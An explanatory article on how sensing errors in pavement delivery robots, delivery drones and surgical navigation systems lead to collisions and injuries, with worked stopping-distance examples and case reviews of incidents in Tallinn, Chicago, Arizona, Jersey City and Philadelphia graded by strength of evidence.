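# How perception errors in delivery robots and medical robots cause physical harm

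## How a sensing error becomes an injury

Delivery robots carry meals, groceries and parcels to customers along pavements or through the air. Medical robots hold, guide or move instruments during an operation. Both act on a picture of their surroundings that software builds from sensor readings. A perception error is a difference between that picture and what is there. Many of these errors do no harm, but some end in a collision, a falling aircraft or an instrument in the wrong part of a patient's body. The outcome depends largely on how fast the robot moves, how much room it has and whether the software's output controls the movement directly or goes through a person first.

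### The machines and the people who control them

A pavement robot is a small wheeled vehicle, usually a locked container on four or six wheels, that shares the footway with pedestrians and crosses roads. Starship Technologies, which Ahti Heinla and Janus Friis founded in 2014, had 2,700 of them in December 2025, making about 100,000 road crossings a day, according to Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* (2025). Each weighs about 36 kg empty, travels at about 6.4 km/h and carries twelve cameras, radar and time-of-flight sensors, which measure distance by timing reflected light. Those figures come from Starship Technologies' *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?*

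Software drives these robots on most journeys. Starship Technologies describes them as "Level 4", a car industry term for a vehicle that drives itself within set conditions and needs no human ready at the controls. The company tells pedestrians that a remote assistant constantly monitors the robots. But its head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, told the Estonian public broadcaster in October 2026 that an office team takes over when necessary, and that constantly monitoring several thousand robots would be physically impossible and economically unsustainable (ERR News, *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*). His account is the better guide because it is more specific and less flattering to the company. People used to do far more of the driving. In January 2018, Starship's robots could cross a road independently only half the time, and the company employed 100 remote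 operators (MIT Technology Review, 2018).

A delivery drone is an uncrewed aircraft that lands at the customer's address or lowers its load there. Its flight computer normally steers it along a route set by planning software. A remote pilot supervises and can order the drone to hold, turn back or land, but seldom steers by hand.

In the operating theatre, a person is much more directly involved. A surgical navigation system tracks an instrument and shows its tip on the patient's scan, much as a satnav shows a car on a map, while the surgeon moves the instrument and does the cutting. A surgeon-controlled robot moves instruments inside the body, but only as the surgeon directs. The best-known example is the da Vinci system, made by the US company Intuitive Surgical. In *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says such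 a machine is not a robot because it cannot operate without direct human control.

A few machines do not fit the FDA's description. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) found 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 42 (86%) worked under continuous surgeon control. Four could carry out preprogrammed actions for a particular task. For example, the AquaBeam system removes prostate tissue with a robotically controlled waterjet once the treatment map is complete. Three more could also generate a plan for the individual patient. One of these, the TSolution One, mills bone for hip and knee implants while the surgeon watches the cutting tool. In all seven, the surgeon still reviews and decides what the machine will do.

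Authors disagree about how autonomous robotic bone milling is. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at level 3 of five. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, call robotic bone milling a level-4 action on a different scale. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical report of the International Electrotechnical Commission that, instead of using a single number, divides autonomy into generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. For a bone-milling robot, the software generates the plan and the machine executes it, while the surgeon selects and monitors. For a pavement robot on an ordinary trip, software does all four.

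### From sensing to contact

When a pavement robot reaches the edge of a road, its cameras and radar turn light and radio echoes into numbers. This is the sensing step. In the interpretation step, detection software converts the numbers into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a speed. Other software handles localisation, which estimates the robot's own position on a map. *Robots and road users* (Starship Technologies, 2022) explains that the company's robots cross only at places it has mapped in advance, so localisation matters for safe crossing. An error in it can put the robot on the wrong side of a kerb even when the list of objects is correct. Planning software then combines the objects with the map and chooses an action, such as waiting or crossing, which the motors and brakes carry out. A collision happens if the robot and something else reach the same place at the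 same time, but a robot can also cause an injury without touching the person who is hurt. In Tallinn in October 2026, passengers fell inside a bus after its driver braked for a pavement robot.

A delivery robot may have only seconds to spare when it crosses a road. Starship Technologies says its robots' sensors can detect moving objects up to 90 metres away. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about 6.5 seconds, and a robot at 6.4 km/h needs about 4 seconds to cross a seven-metre road, so detection at full range leaves about 2.5 seconds to spare. If the software first detects the car at 45 metres, the car arrives after 3.2 seconds, while the robot is still in the road.

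Surgical guidance follows similar steps with different hardware. In a common arrangement, a tracking camera follows markers on the instrument and on a reference frame fixed to the patient. In registration, which takes the place of localisation, software aligns the patient's scan with the patient's body, usually by matching points or surfaces that appear in both. The screen then shows the instrument tip on the scan, and the surgeon or robot plans the next movement from that display before a drill, needle or blade touches tissue. Registration errors carry through to every later step. If someone knocks the reference frame, later positions can be wrong while the display looks normal. Rivkin and colleagues showed that accidental contact between the frame and instruments is more likely when the frame is close to the surgical site, as *Computed tomography and structured light imaging guided orthopedic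 navigation puncture system* reports. Surgeons often want the frame close because it then follows the anatomy better.

Both chains repeat many times a second, so a mistake in one camera frame may disappear before the brakes respond. But a mistake that persists across many cycles can affect the whole manoeuvre.

### Kinds of perception error

| Error | What is wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
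| Missed detection | The software does not report something that is present | A child's scooter lies across the pavement and the software reports a clear path |
| False detection | The software reports something that is absent | A shadow registers as an obstacle and the robot halts for nothing |
| Wrong class | The object is real but carries the wrong label | A red pedestrian light enters the object list as green |
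| Wrong position | The object, or the robot itself, is not where the software places it | The robot's map position is half a metre off, so a kerb seems to lie beside the wheels when it lies beneath them |
| Late result | The report describes an earlier moment | A cyclist at 15 km/h has moved two metres since the half-second-old position that the planner is using |
| Unjustified confidence | The stated certainty exceeds what the sensor data support | A camera facing low sun yields "road clear" with a 99% score |

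Researchers on self-driving cars classify perception errors in slightly different ways. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists four kinds: missed objects, false objects, wrong classes and wrong parameters, such as an object's position. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) has a separate category for a vehicle's failure to locate itself on the map, and groups a misread traffic light with errors in another road user's size, orientation or speed.

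Whether a detection counts as missed depends on a convention. Testers commonly compare the box that software draws around an object with the true box, dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a benchmark that requires a ratio of at least 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian, so a box with a ratio of 0.6 would count as detecting a pedestrian but not a car.

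The danger of a perception error depends on its direction and on how far the object is from the robot, so a detector's average accuracy over all distances is of rather little use to a safety engineer. If the software places an approaching car too far away or misses it entirely, a dangerous situation looks safe, and the vehicle may not brake when it should. The opposite error makes a safe situation look dangerous and leads to unwanted braking. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) sorts perception errors into these two groups. *The missing link* (2021) adds that missing the same vehicle may be hazardous close by and benign far away, so a safety argument can concentrate on patterns such as "misses within 20 metres".

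Angular errors also cause larger position errors at greater distances. If a camera has turned by 5° on its mount, the robot misplaces an object 20 metres away by about 1.7 metres. A 2° error in the angle of an instrument that extends 60 millimetres into a patient moves the tip by about 2 millimetres, and a nerve or an artery may lie within that distance.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) directly compares several types of perception error in simulation. A self-driving car had to cross a junction without traffic lights, in front of five vehicles with right of way. In 9,661 runs, the researchers corrupted the information passing from the car's perception software to its control software. In another 8,695 baseline runs, with only ordinary sensor noise, the car collided in about one crossing per hundred.

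Hiding a vehicle multiplied those odds by 5.2, and blanking out a sector of the view multiplied them by 4.9. A rotated view multiplied them by 2.5, a phantom vehicle by 2.2, and a delay of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds by 1.8. The estimate for misjudging every vehicle's distance by a fixed proportion was 1.5, but its uncertainty range was 0.7 to 2.7, so it is unclear from this experiment whether that error mattered.

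The ranking can't be assumed to hold for delivery robots, because it depends on the amount of each error the researchers introduced (a longer delay would presumably have had a worse effect), a deliberately simple controller and traffic at up to 54 km/h. Phantom detections still deserve attention because they more than doubled the odds of a crash in this study, even though they can seem like harmless excess caution.

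### Other faults in the same accident

Nascimento and colleagues divide a vehicle into perception, control and actuators, which helps to separate causes. In a planning fault, for example, the software measures a bus's position and speed correctly, but the planner accepts a gap that is too short. In a mechanical fault, perception and planning are both correct, but a brake slips or a wheel jams. Human operators also make mistakes. After a remotely driven taxi crashed in Tallinn in 2026, police said its operator had stopped at a red light and then driven on through the junction, IntelliNews reported, and the taxi company said the vehicle's systems had functioned normally.

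As a rough test, if the accident would still have happened had the robot's software perceived the scene correctly, perception was not the cause.

Hardware faults and perception errors are hard to separate at the sensor. A cracked camera chip is a hardware fault, but it affects the robot's behaviour as a perception error would, because the planner receives a false picture either way. Nascimento and colleagues show a case in which an insect landed on a vehicle's undamaged rear camera and the software that assembles the all-round view produced a giant fly blocking the surroundings.

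One accident often involves several faults because each step offers a chance to catch mistakes from the step before. A robot whose camera misses a car may still detect it by radar, a remote operator may intervene, or the driver may brake. Harm usually requires more than one of these safeguards to fail. Sometimes a single condition defeats several at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Darkness, for example, can degrade a robot's camera images and also hide the robot from an approaching driver. Starship attributed the Tallinn bus collision to darkness, a lit billboard behind the traffic lights, signals that lined up from the robot's viewpoint and a malfunctioning light sensor, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*. Classifying such a collision only as a perception error would leave out most of what an engineer needs to prevent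 another.

### How well the evidence supports a cause

The explanation comes from Starship, whose robot was in the road, and not from an outside investigator. It may well be right, and it includes an admission about the company's own sensor. Strength of attribution, meaning how well the evidence supports a perception cause, has four grades.

- Found by an independent investigation. A body with no stake in the result, such as a national accident investigator, has examined the evidence and named the cause.
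- Stated by the operator. The company that runs or makes the machine gives the explanation. It usually holds the sensor logs, and it also has customers, insurers and regulators to think about.
- Alleged by a claimant. An injured person, or a lawyer acting for one, blames the machine's perception. Claimants can describe the harm at first hand but rarely have the logs.
- Unknown. Nobody has publicly established what the software reported at the time.

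The grade applies only to the cause of the harm. A patient's injury can be certain even when its cause is unknown. Adverse event reports therefore need particular care. They notify a regulator that a device was involved in, or may have contributed to, harm or a malfunction. Reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, are not enough on their own to establish that the display was wrong.

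### Stopping distance

For a robot that drives itself, the step from error to contact has a simple geometry. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay between the moment an obstacle comes into view and the moment the brakes act, and a the deceleration. The first term is the ground the robot covers at full speed during the delay. The second is the braking distance.

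A robot moving at 8 km/h (2.22 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², travels 1.11 metres before the brakes act and 1.23 metres after, so it needs about 2.35 metres to stop. If the software first reports an obstacle at 1.5 metres, only 0.39 metres remain for braking. The robot then hits the obstacle at √(2.22² − 2 × 2 × 0.39), or about 1.8 m/s, having lost less than a fifth of its speed. The harm to a person's leg also depends on the robot's mass and shape, and crash tests are needed to assess it.

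To avoid contact, the robot would have to cut its delay to 0.12 seconds or brake roughly three times as hard, at about 6.3 m/s². If the software first reports the obstacle at less than 1.11 metres, the robot hits it at full speed, as if it had never detected it. Late results increase the delay, t. The delays in the simulated-car experiment, 0.29 and 0.58 seconds, would add 0.64 and 1.29 metres to this robot's stopping distance.

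The formula assumes a level surface, steady braking and a stationary obstacle, but pedestrians move. The robot in the example takes 1.6 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 2.3 metres. The robot therefore needs a sensing range of about 4.6 metres for that person, nearly double the distance the formula gives.

### Braking robots and trusting surgeons

When a pavement robot is unsure what it has sensed, it can stop, and a needless stop usually does little more than delay a delivery. Starship Technologies says that its robots slow down when an object is beside them and stop completely when one is in front. Stopping in a road can be dangerous. OECD's *Self-Driving Bus Collides with Tram on First Passenger Day in Gothenburg* (2026) records that a tram ran into the bus from behind after the bus braked. Nobody was hurt, and the braking may have had nothing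 to do with perception, but the collision shows that the safety of stopping depends on where the vehicle stops. A drone has even fewer options, because hovering drains its battery and landing puts it on whatever lies below.

In surgical navigation, a wrong position on the screen harms no one until a surgeon acts on it. A surgeon who knows the anatomy may notice that the display does not match the tissue, but this safeguard is inconsistent. People who rely on automation make two kinds of mistake, which *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces to research from the 1990s: they follow a wrong recommendation, or they fail to act because the system gave no warning. A surgeon using a navigation display can make both mistakes by drilling where the screen wrongly shows safe bone and taking the absence of a warning as confirmation.

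The format of the software's output can also make people overconfident. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* points out that a probability with two decimal places may look more certain than the data behind it justify.

The surgeon's attention is also limited. *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery* reports that both conventional and robot-assisted navigation make the surgeon look away from the patient to a separate screen. It cites an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which distraction lengthened simulated keyhole-surgery tasks by 30 to 40%. Projecting the guidance onto the surgeon's view of the patient removes the need to look away, but the surgeon may then overlook other things. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* cites studies in which drivers with a projected display were less likely to see pedestrians, and pilots with a head-mounted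 display held their course better but missed more critical events. Four of the fourteen papers in that review tested whether surgeons have the same problem.

A surgeon using a robot that mills bone has to decide whether to trust it earlier in the procedure, before cutting starts. Gumbs and colleagues explain that the surgeon validates the plan and registers the anatomy, and the robot then removes bone in a programmed sequence under supervision. If the registration is a few millimetres out, the robot can cut exactly the planned shape in the wrong place, and its smooth motion gives the watching surgeon little reason to intervene. The surgeon can halt the tool at any time but can't restore bone it has already removed.

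## Incidents on pavements and at crossings

Unlike a robot controlled by a surgeon, a pavement robot on an ordinary trip acts on what it perceives without a person checking first. When its perception is wrong, bystanders see only the resulting movement, and the company holds the records that could explain it. Companies have given explanations for three of six incidents between 2023 and 2026: a collision with a bus in Tallinn and two broken bus shelters in Chicago. In the other three, at Arizona State University, in Jersey City and in Philadelphia, nobody has publicly shown that a perception error was the cause.

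### Tallinn: a red light and a braking bus

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, in the dark and during rush hour, a Starship robot working for the delivery platform Bolt reached a pedestrian crossing at the junction of Luise and Tehnika streets in central Tallinn. According to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, the municipal bus company, Tallinn Transport (TLT), said that the robot drove onto the crossing on a red light and that the bus driver and other road users had confirmed this. The driver braked sharply, and several standing passengers fell. Footage from the bus shows that the bus still hit the robot and pushed it along the road.

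TLT said that "up to nine" passengers were injured. A later article, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026), reported at least nine. TLT's account of the next few minutes is a reason for caution. TLT board member Andrei Novikov told ERR News that the driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance, and nobody said yes. The driver and TLT's control centre then agreed that the bus should continue its route. One passenger later complained to TLT about their health. People can notice an injury hours after a fall, so nine injuries are possible, but the number is an upper estimate from one of the parties to the collision.

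How badly the passengers fell depended on how hard the bus driver braked. Novikov thought the driver had not braked as hard as possible and that a harder stop would have had much worse consequences, according to ERR's *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*. He also did not know whether the driver could tell at once if the object was a robot, an animal or a cyclist. A driver who recognises a small delivery robot might choose to brake gently and hit it, but one who thinks it may be a cyclist has to brake hard and risk injuring the passengers.

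#### Starship's explanation

Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, said that the robot had failed to interpret the signals, and pointed to the darkness, the lit billboard and the alignment of pedestrian and vehicle lights. To read a traffic light, a robot has to find the lamp that applies to it and recognise the lamp's colour. A bright advertisement could interfere with both steps. The alignment could lead the software to recognise a green light correctly but mistake a vehicle signal for the pedestrian one. In either case, the robot registers a red pedestrian signal as permission to cross, which is a wrong-class error.

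The misread signal explains why the robot set off, but not why it was still in the road when the bus arrived. According to El Cronista, Aaviksoo also said that the robot may have decided to cross partly because no vehicles were approaching it. This suggests that the robot checked for traffic and found none. The bus may have been out of range or out of view at that moment, in which case the traffic check worked as designed and the misread signal was the main failure. If the bus was in view and the software missed it, two safeguards failed within seconds of each other. The robot's logs could show which of these happened.

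Aaviksoo's reported remark about the robot's light sensing is the least certain part of the explanation. In El Cronista's English text, he says that the light sensor did not work properly. The Spanish version, *Un robot de reparto cruzó en rojo, chocó y huyó*, uses the phrase "sensibilidad lumínica" (light sensitivity). A technician can replace a broken sensor in one robot, but poor sensitivity could be a design limit that affects every robot in the fleet at any dark junction with a bright advertisement.

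ERR's Estonian account of its interview with Aaviksoo mentions neither a broken sensor nor poor sensitivity. It quotes him saying that the improvements will be mainly to software, which fits the robot misinterpreting sensor data better than a broken part. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, also mentions no sensor fault. It lists only the night-time lighting, the advertisement and the aligned signals as Starship's reasons. A hardware fault is still possible, but the only evidence for it is one translated remark.

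#### Whether the robot fled

TLT said that the robot left before the police arrived. According to ERR News, Novikov told the Russian-language service of Estonia's public broadcaster that it "fled, if you can put it that way". Aaviksoo disputed this. He said that after the collision the robot contacted Starship's office team, whose job was to move it out of the traffic, and then waited by the kerb for about ten minutes. He said the situation had seemed clear because the bus had gone and Starship had detected no police or rescue vehicles. The Machine Record adds that Starship bases its version on telemetry, the data a robot sends to the company.

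Some retellings differ on the order of events. In El Cronista's account, the robot stays for ten minutes before it contacts the team. In *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026), a Russian-language report, the impact throws the robot to the far side of the road, and the robot then drives on.

TLT's and Starship's accounts conflict less than the word "fled" suggests. TLT itself says that the bus resumed its route. If the robot waited for ten minutes and the police came later, it left before they arrived but did not flee. Starship's telemetry would show how long the robot stayed, and an outside investigator would need to see it.

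In Estonia, an operator's legal duties after an accident depend partly on what the operator can perceive. Maria Pashkevich, who heads road safety at the country's Transport Administration, told ERR News that a robot's operator or user must make sure that it stops and poses no further danger. If the operator can tell that someone has been hurt, for example through a camera, they must also notify the emergency services. Low-mounted cameras on a robot in the road are badly placed to show passengers who have fallen inside a bus. A remote team could therefore see a damaged robot, a departing bus and no obvious casualty, and conclude that nothing serious had happened.

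Lauri Potsepp of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau explained that injured passengers can claim from the bus's insurer regardless of who caused the collision. The insurer may then recover the money from the robot's owner if the robot or its operator was to blame. Passengers can therefore be compensated before anyone has examined the robot's software, and a recovery claim between the companies may be more likely than the passengers' claims to lead to a finding about the cause of the collision.

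TLT filed a police report, and Starship promised to share the results of its internal investigation with the police and the public. The Machine Record's entry is based on press reports, the latest from 8 November 2026, and doesn't link to any documents from a regulator or court. Witnesses support the claim that the robot crossed on red, and Starship accepted it in its explanation. The reason the robot crossed on red is graded "stated by the operator".

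#### Two earlier collisions in the city

A robot can collide with something it has detected, so a collision alone does not prove a perception error. In 2017 a car and a Starship robot collided at a crossing on Nõmme tee, a street in Tallinn, while the robot had a green light. Allan Martinson, then a business manager at Starship, said that the robot's sensor had detected the car but that the robot drove on because it had right of way, according to Delfi's *Kristiines põrkasid kokku pakirobot ja auto, seaduse järgi oli robotil eesõigus*. He said Starship had taught the robot not to cross in other situations. If he was right, the software detected the car correctly but made a bad decision based on the assumption that the driver would give way. The robot got a few scratches and nobody was hurt.

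The collision of 22 April 2020 is harder to explain. A bus was turning right in the Mustamäe district while a robot stood on the pavement, apparently waiting to cross. When about a third of the bus had passed the turn, the robot set off and drove into the bus's right wheel, the driver told Rus.Postimees (*Невозможное возможно?*). Both vehicles were scratched, and again no one was injured. The driver said that a representative of the robot's company at first called such a collision impossible, but after watching the camera recording accepted that the robot had run into the bus.

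The recording shows what the robot did but not why, because several different errors would produce the same movement on an outside camera. The software may have lost track of the bus once its front had passed, or placed its side too far away. It may also have tracked the bus correctly but misjudged the path of the bus's rear half.

### Chicago: two broken bus shelters

On 22 March 2026, at about 4 p.m., a Serve Robotics robot crashed through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town district. At about 8.30 a.m. two days later, a robot from a competitor, Coco Robotics, hit a shelter in Lincoln Park. *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), an article on the website of the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory, gives both companies' explanations. Neither crash led to a reported injury, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots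 Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage*. Either could have injured someone waiting for a bus.

#### Serve: three sensors at once

Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that its robots have three internal sensors and several cameras, arranged on what he called a "Swiss cheese" approach. Each safeguard has gaps, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and an error gets through only if the gaps in every safeguard line up. Kashani said that when one sensor fails, the others usually catch the failure, but that in West Town all three failed simultaneously, which he called unusual.

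Kashani said that three components "failed", but his evidence suggests that all three were working and none detected the pane. He said that video from the robot's viewpoint showed glass that was difficult to see. Three breakdowns at the same moment would be a remarkable coincidence without a shared fault such as a lost power supply. Clear glass lets most light through, so a camera records the scene behind it, and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, may receive its echo from a wall on the far side. Sensors that depend on light can therefore all miss the pane for much the same reason.

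If all three of the robot's sensors relied on light, the West Town crash was a common-cause failure, and adding a fourth light-based sensor would have helped little. This is an inference, because Serve did not say in its reported remarks what physical principle each sensor uses. After the crash, Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters, which requires them to know where a shelter is but not to see the glass.

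#### Coco: poor light and an operator's decision

Carl Hansen, a vice president of Coco, blamed the crash on "a combination of environmental conditions and operator judgment". He said that muted light made the shelter's glass difficult to detect through the robot's sensors, and that a remote operator then decided to steer around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter. He also said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction".

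These statements are compatible because a camera that works as its maker intended can still fail to reveal a clear pane in dull light. In Coco's version, the pane was beyond what the sensors could show, and the operator treated the gap between the posts as open.

The remote operator is supposed to be a safeguard against the robot's mistakes, but sees the street through the robot's cameras. If the glass is invisible in the image, neither the operator nor the detection software can detect it. The operator's one advantage is general knowledge, since a person who recognises a bus shelter can expect glass between its posts. Coco relied on this knowledge after the crash when it told its operators that robots should never travel through bus shelters, "regardless of perceived visibility".

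The crash depended on both poor perception and operator error, so blaming human error alone would be misleading. The operator would probably have taken another route if the image or a software warning had shown the pane. Even with the poor image, following a rule against entering shelters would have prevented the harm. Coco's explanation includes both faults, although its denial of a sensor malfunction draws attention to the operator's error.

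#### How unusual the conditions were

Serve stressed that a simultaneous failure of its three sensors was unusual, and Coco said its crash was the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. But the weather on both days was cloudy and about 35°F (2°C), which is typical for Chicago in March, and two companies with different robots broke the same type of structure within two days. This doesn't prove a shared cause, especially as a person was steering one of the robots, but it makes a one-off explanation for each crash less persuasive, because any pavement robot in the city will encounter clear panes in dull light again.

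Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested a possible reason for the timing. Dirt and snow collect on shelter glass during the winter and make it easier to detect, and rain can then wash it clean. He was willing to bet that changes in illumination and reflection had played a part, but this was an outside expert's guess, and he was not reporting an examination of either robot. If he is right, a robot could pass a shelter safely for months and then fail to detect it after one wet night, without any change that its operators would notice. Tests on dirty glass would then overstate how well the robot detects clean glass.

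According to the OECD's incident entry, failures in the robots' AI navigation systems caused the crashes. The entry's text is labelled "AI generated" and omits the Coco operator's decision. It is the weakest available source on cause, and the companies' statements are better evidence even though the companies have an interest in the matter. Both crashes are graded "stated by the operator".

### Two people hurt by robots

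The robots in Arizona and New Jersey reportedly struck people or drove into their path, and the injuries are more serious than any reported from Chicago. There is much less evidence about what the robots sensed.

#### Arizona State University, September 2023

A Starship robot on the university's campus knocked down and injured an employee after "abruptly changing direction", according to a police report that 404 Media obtained for *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. The robot began to drive away, then reversed again and headed towards her while she was still on the ground. A Starship employee asked the police for her details so that he could offer her the company's insurance information and "promo codes" for discounts on food deliveries.

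A lawsuit pending in November 2026 appears to concern the same fall. According to Wilkins, the claimant is a 73-year-old Arizona woman who alleges that a Starship robot pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. The published passages of the police report describe a second approach but do not mention repeated impacts. The difference could matter in court because a single unexpected reversal and repeated impacts would need different explanations.

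The police report is a useful early official record of the fall and the robot's movements, but it is not a technical investigation. At least three explanations would fit the behaviour it describes. The software may have failed to detect a person lying low behind the robot. It may have detected her but chosen a poor manoeuvre, such as backing away from an obstacle in front without leaving enough room behind. Or a remote operator may have been steering. Starship's assurance that its robots stop for an object in front of them has limited relevance to a robot in reverse.

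Nobody has shown that a perception error caused the fall, and the strength of attribution is "unknown". A court could still find Starship responsible without deciding which part of the robot had gone wrong.

#### Jersey City, 22 October 2025

Conor Shannon, 32, was cycling home from work at about 5 p.m. when an Uber Eats delivery robot moved in front of him. He went over the handlebars, landed on his head and shoulder and briefly lost consciousness. 이 (2026), citing NBC and NJ.com in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, reports that Shannon says he suffered concussion and a broken collarbone and is still receiving treatment, including physiotherapy. News 12 New Jersey's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026) describes a broken shoulder and a head injury, which may be the same injuries described less precisely.

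Sarah Ahern, a witness, told News 12 New Jersey that she saw the robot pull into the street directly into Shannon's path. She then blocked it with her leg and photographed it before it continued. Her account is good evidence that the robot moved as Shannon described and that it tried to resume its delivery, but she could not have seen whether its software had detected the bicycle.

Avride, which made the robot, said that it was aware of the incident but could not discuss it because of the legal proceedings. Its spokesperson added that the fleet "is programmed to operate in strict accordance with traffic laws and safety regulations". This statement doesn't settle whether perception failed, because a robot programmed to give way to bicycles can't do so if its software doesn't detect them. Avride's website reportedly claims that ultrasonic sensors stop the robot immediately when an unexpected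 object appears in its path, and that it never collides with people or obstacles.

A robot that stops immediately can still cause a collision with a cyclist. A cyclist riding at 20 km/h who takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 9.4 metres to stop. If a robot rolls into the cyclist's path five metres ahead and halts there at once, the cyclist reaches it before starting to brake. To prevent the collision, the robot has to detect the bicycle and predict its path before leaving the kerb. Short-range sensors that cover only the space just in front of the robot cannot do this, however quickly they respond. The speeds and distances in the Jersey City collision may have been different, but an investigator would want to check for this kind of failure.

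Reports differ on whether Shannon has sued. News 12 New Jersey reported in a May 2026 headline that he was suing, but in the article that he had hired a lawyer, Adam Lederman, to sue Uber and Avride. According to 이, Shannon was still planning the lawsuit. Lederman has argued publicly that the companies are "beta testing" their machines (trying out unfinished products) on residents. This accusation concerns the decision to deploy the robots and does not identify a sensing fault. No perception cause has been shown here either.

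Lederman also suggested that this might be the first reported case of a delivery robot seriously injuring someone. Another account describes it more narrowly as the first reported injury in New Jersey. The narrower claim is safer because the Arizona incident happened two years earlier and the published police account does not establish how severe the injuries there were.

### Philadelphia: a robot against the signal

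A video from Philadelphia shows another Avride-built Uber Eats robot entering a crossing against a stop signal, where a truck turning right hit it. The robot paused, displayed heart-shaped eyes and went on with a damaged wheel, according to FOX 29's *Food delivery robot struck by truck while crossing street in Philadelphia*. FOX 29 mentions no injury to a person and gives no cause. There is no evidence that Starship's explanation of the outwardly similar incident in Tallinn applies here. The software may have misread the signal, it may have read the signal correctly and set off because of a planning fault, or a remote operator may have sent the robot across.

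### The cases side by side

The table gives an error type only where the operator's explanation supports one. "Unknown" in the last column refers only to the cause, not to whether the injury occurred.

| Case | Type of error | Harm | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, 2017 | None, on Starship's account: the sensor detected the car | Scratches to the robot | Stated by the operator |
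| Tallinn, April 2020 | Unknown | Scratches to the bus and the robot | Unknown |
| Arizona State University, September 2023 | Unknown | A university employee fell and was injured | Unknown |
| Jersey City, October 2025 | Unknown | A cyclist reported concussion and a broken collarbone | Unknown |
| Chicago, 22 March 2026 (Serve) | Missed detection of glass | Broken shelter glass | Stated by the operator |
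| Chicago, 24 March 2026 (Coco) | Missed detection of glass, together with a remote operator's decision | Damage to a shelter | Stated by the operator |
| Tallinn, October 2026 | Wrong class: a red signal taken as permission to cross | Up to nine bus passengers injured, according to the bus company | Stated by the operator |
| Philadelphia, 2026 | Unknown | Damaged wheel on the robot | Unknown |

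None of these cases has the highest grade, because no independent investigation established a cause. The known causes come from companies that had reasons to give an explanation and some freedom in choosing it. In Tallinn and Chicago, all three companies described their incident as exceptional, unusual or the first of its kind. They may be correct, but an injured person or a city council cannot check this without the logs. The two cases with the most serious individual injuries are in litigation or close to it, which gives a company a strong reason to say little, so the lack of an explanation is weak evidence about what happened.

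Publicity also affects which cases come to light. The Tallinn bus had a camera, a passer-by filmed the Philadelphia robot, and videos of the Chicago crashes spread widely online. A robot that misreads a red light on an empty road injures no one and probably does not make the news, although its error may be identical to the one in Tallinn. Reported injuries are a poor guide to how often robots make dangerous mistakes because they include only cases where a bus, a cyclist or a pedestrian was in the way.

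Official records do not fill this gap. Days after the Tallinn collision, Pashkevich said the Transport Administration's accident database contained no accidents involving a delivery robot in which a person had been hurt. She added that such accidents could have happened without anyone telling the police. The lack of entries could mean that the robots were safe, that accidents went unreported or that new cases had not yet been entered.

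A short list of incidents cannot give an accident rate. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports that the company's robots make more than 125,000 road crossings a day, so a single red-light crossing is almost no evidence of the usual risk at a junction. Case reports can show that particular failures are possible. The Chicago crashes, for example, show that a robot's sensors and a human operator can both miss a clear pane, and engineers can test for that failure without knowing how often it happens.

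## Crash investigations of delivery drones

No outside body has published a cause for any of the pavement collisions. But drones come under aviation law, so an independent body investigates their crashes. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress has charged with investigating every civil aviation accident. It has published findings on several crashes of Amazon's MK30, a drone that takes off vertically on six propellers and then cruises on wings at up to 117 km/h. The MK30 weighs about 35 kg without its parcel, according to the trade publication DroneXL (2026). It releases the parcel at the customer's home from about four metres up, without landing.

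### What an investigation collects

The file on a drone that hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, in October 2025 shows the kinds of evidence investigators use. It includes accounts from first responders and the crane's operator, the crane's dimensions, the weather, the condition of the wreckage, Amazon's description of its route checks, and flight data downloaded from the drone. The narrative appears on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes records from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

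Investigators can use this material to test one party's account against another's. Amazon said that its crews had scanned the area that morning and seen no obstruction. The crane operator's times show that workers put the crane up after the scan, so Amazon's account could be true.

The NTSB also has less at stake in an investigation's findings than an operator does. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) explains that the agency does not assign blame and that US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, although a separate factual report may be admissible. This should make it easier for a company to hand over unfavorable data.

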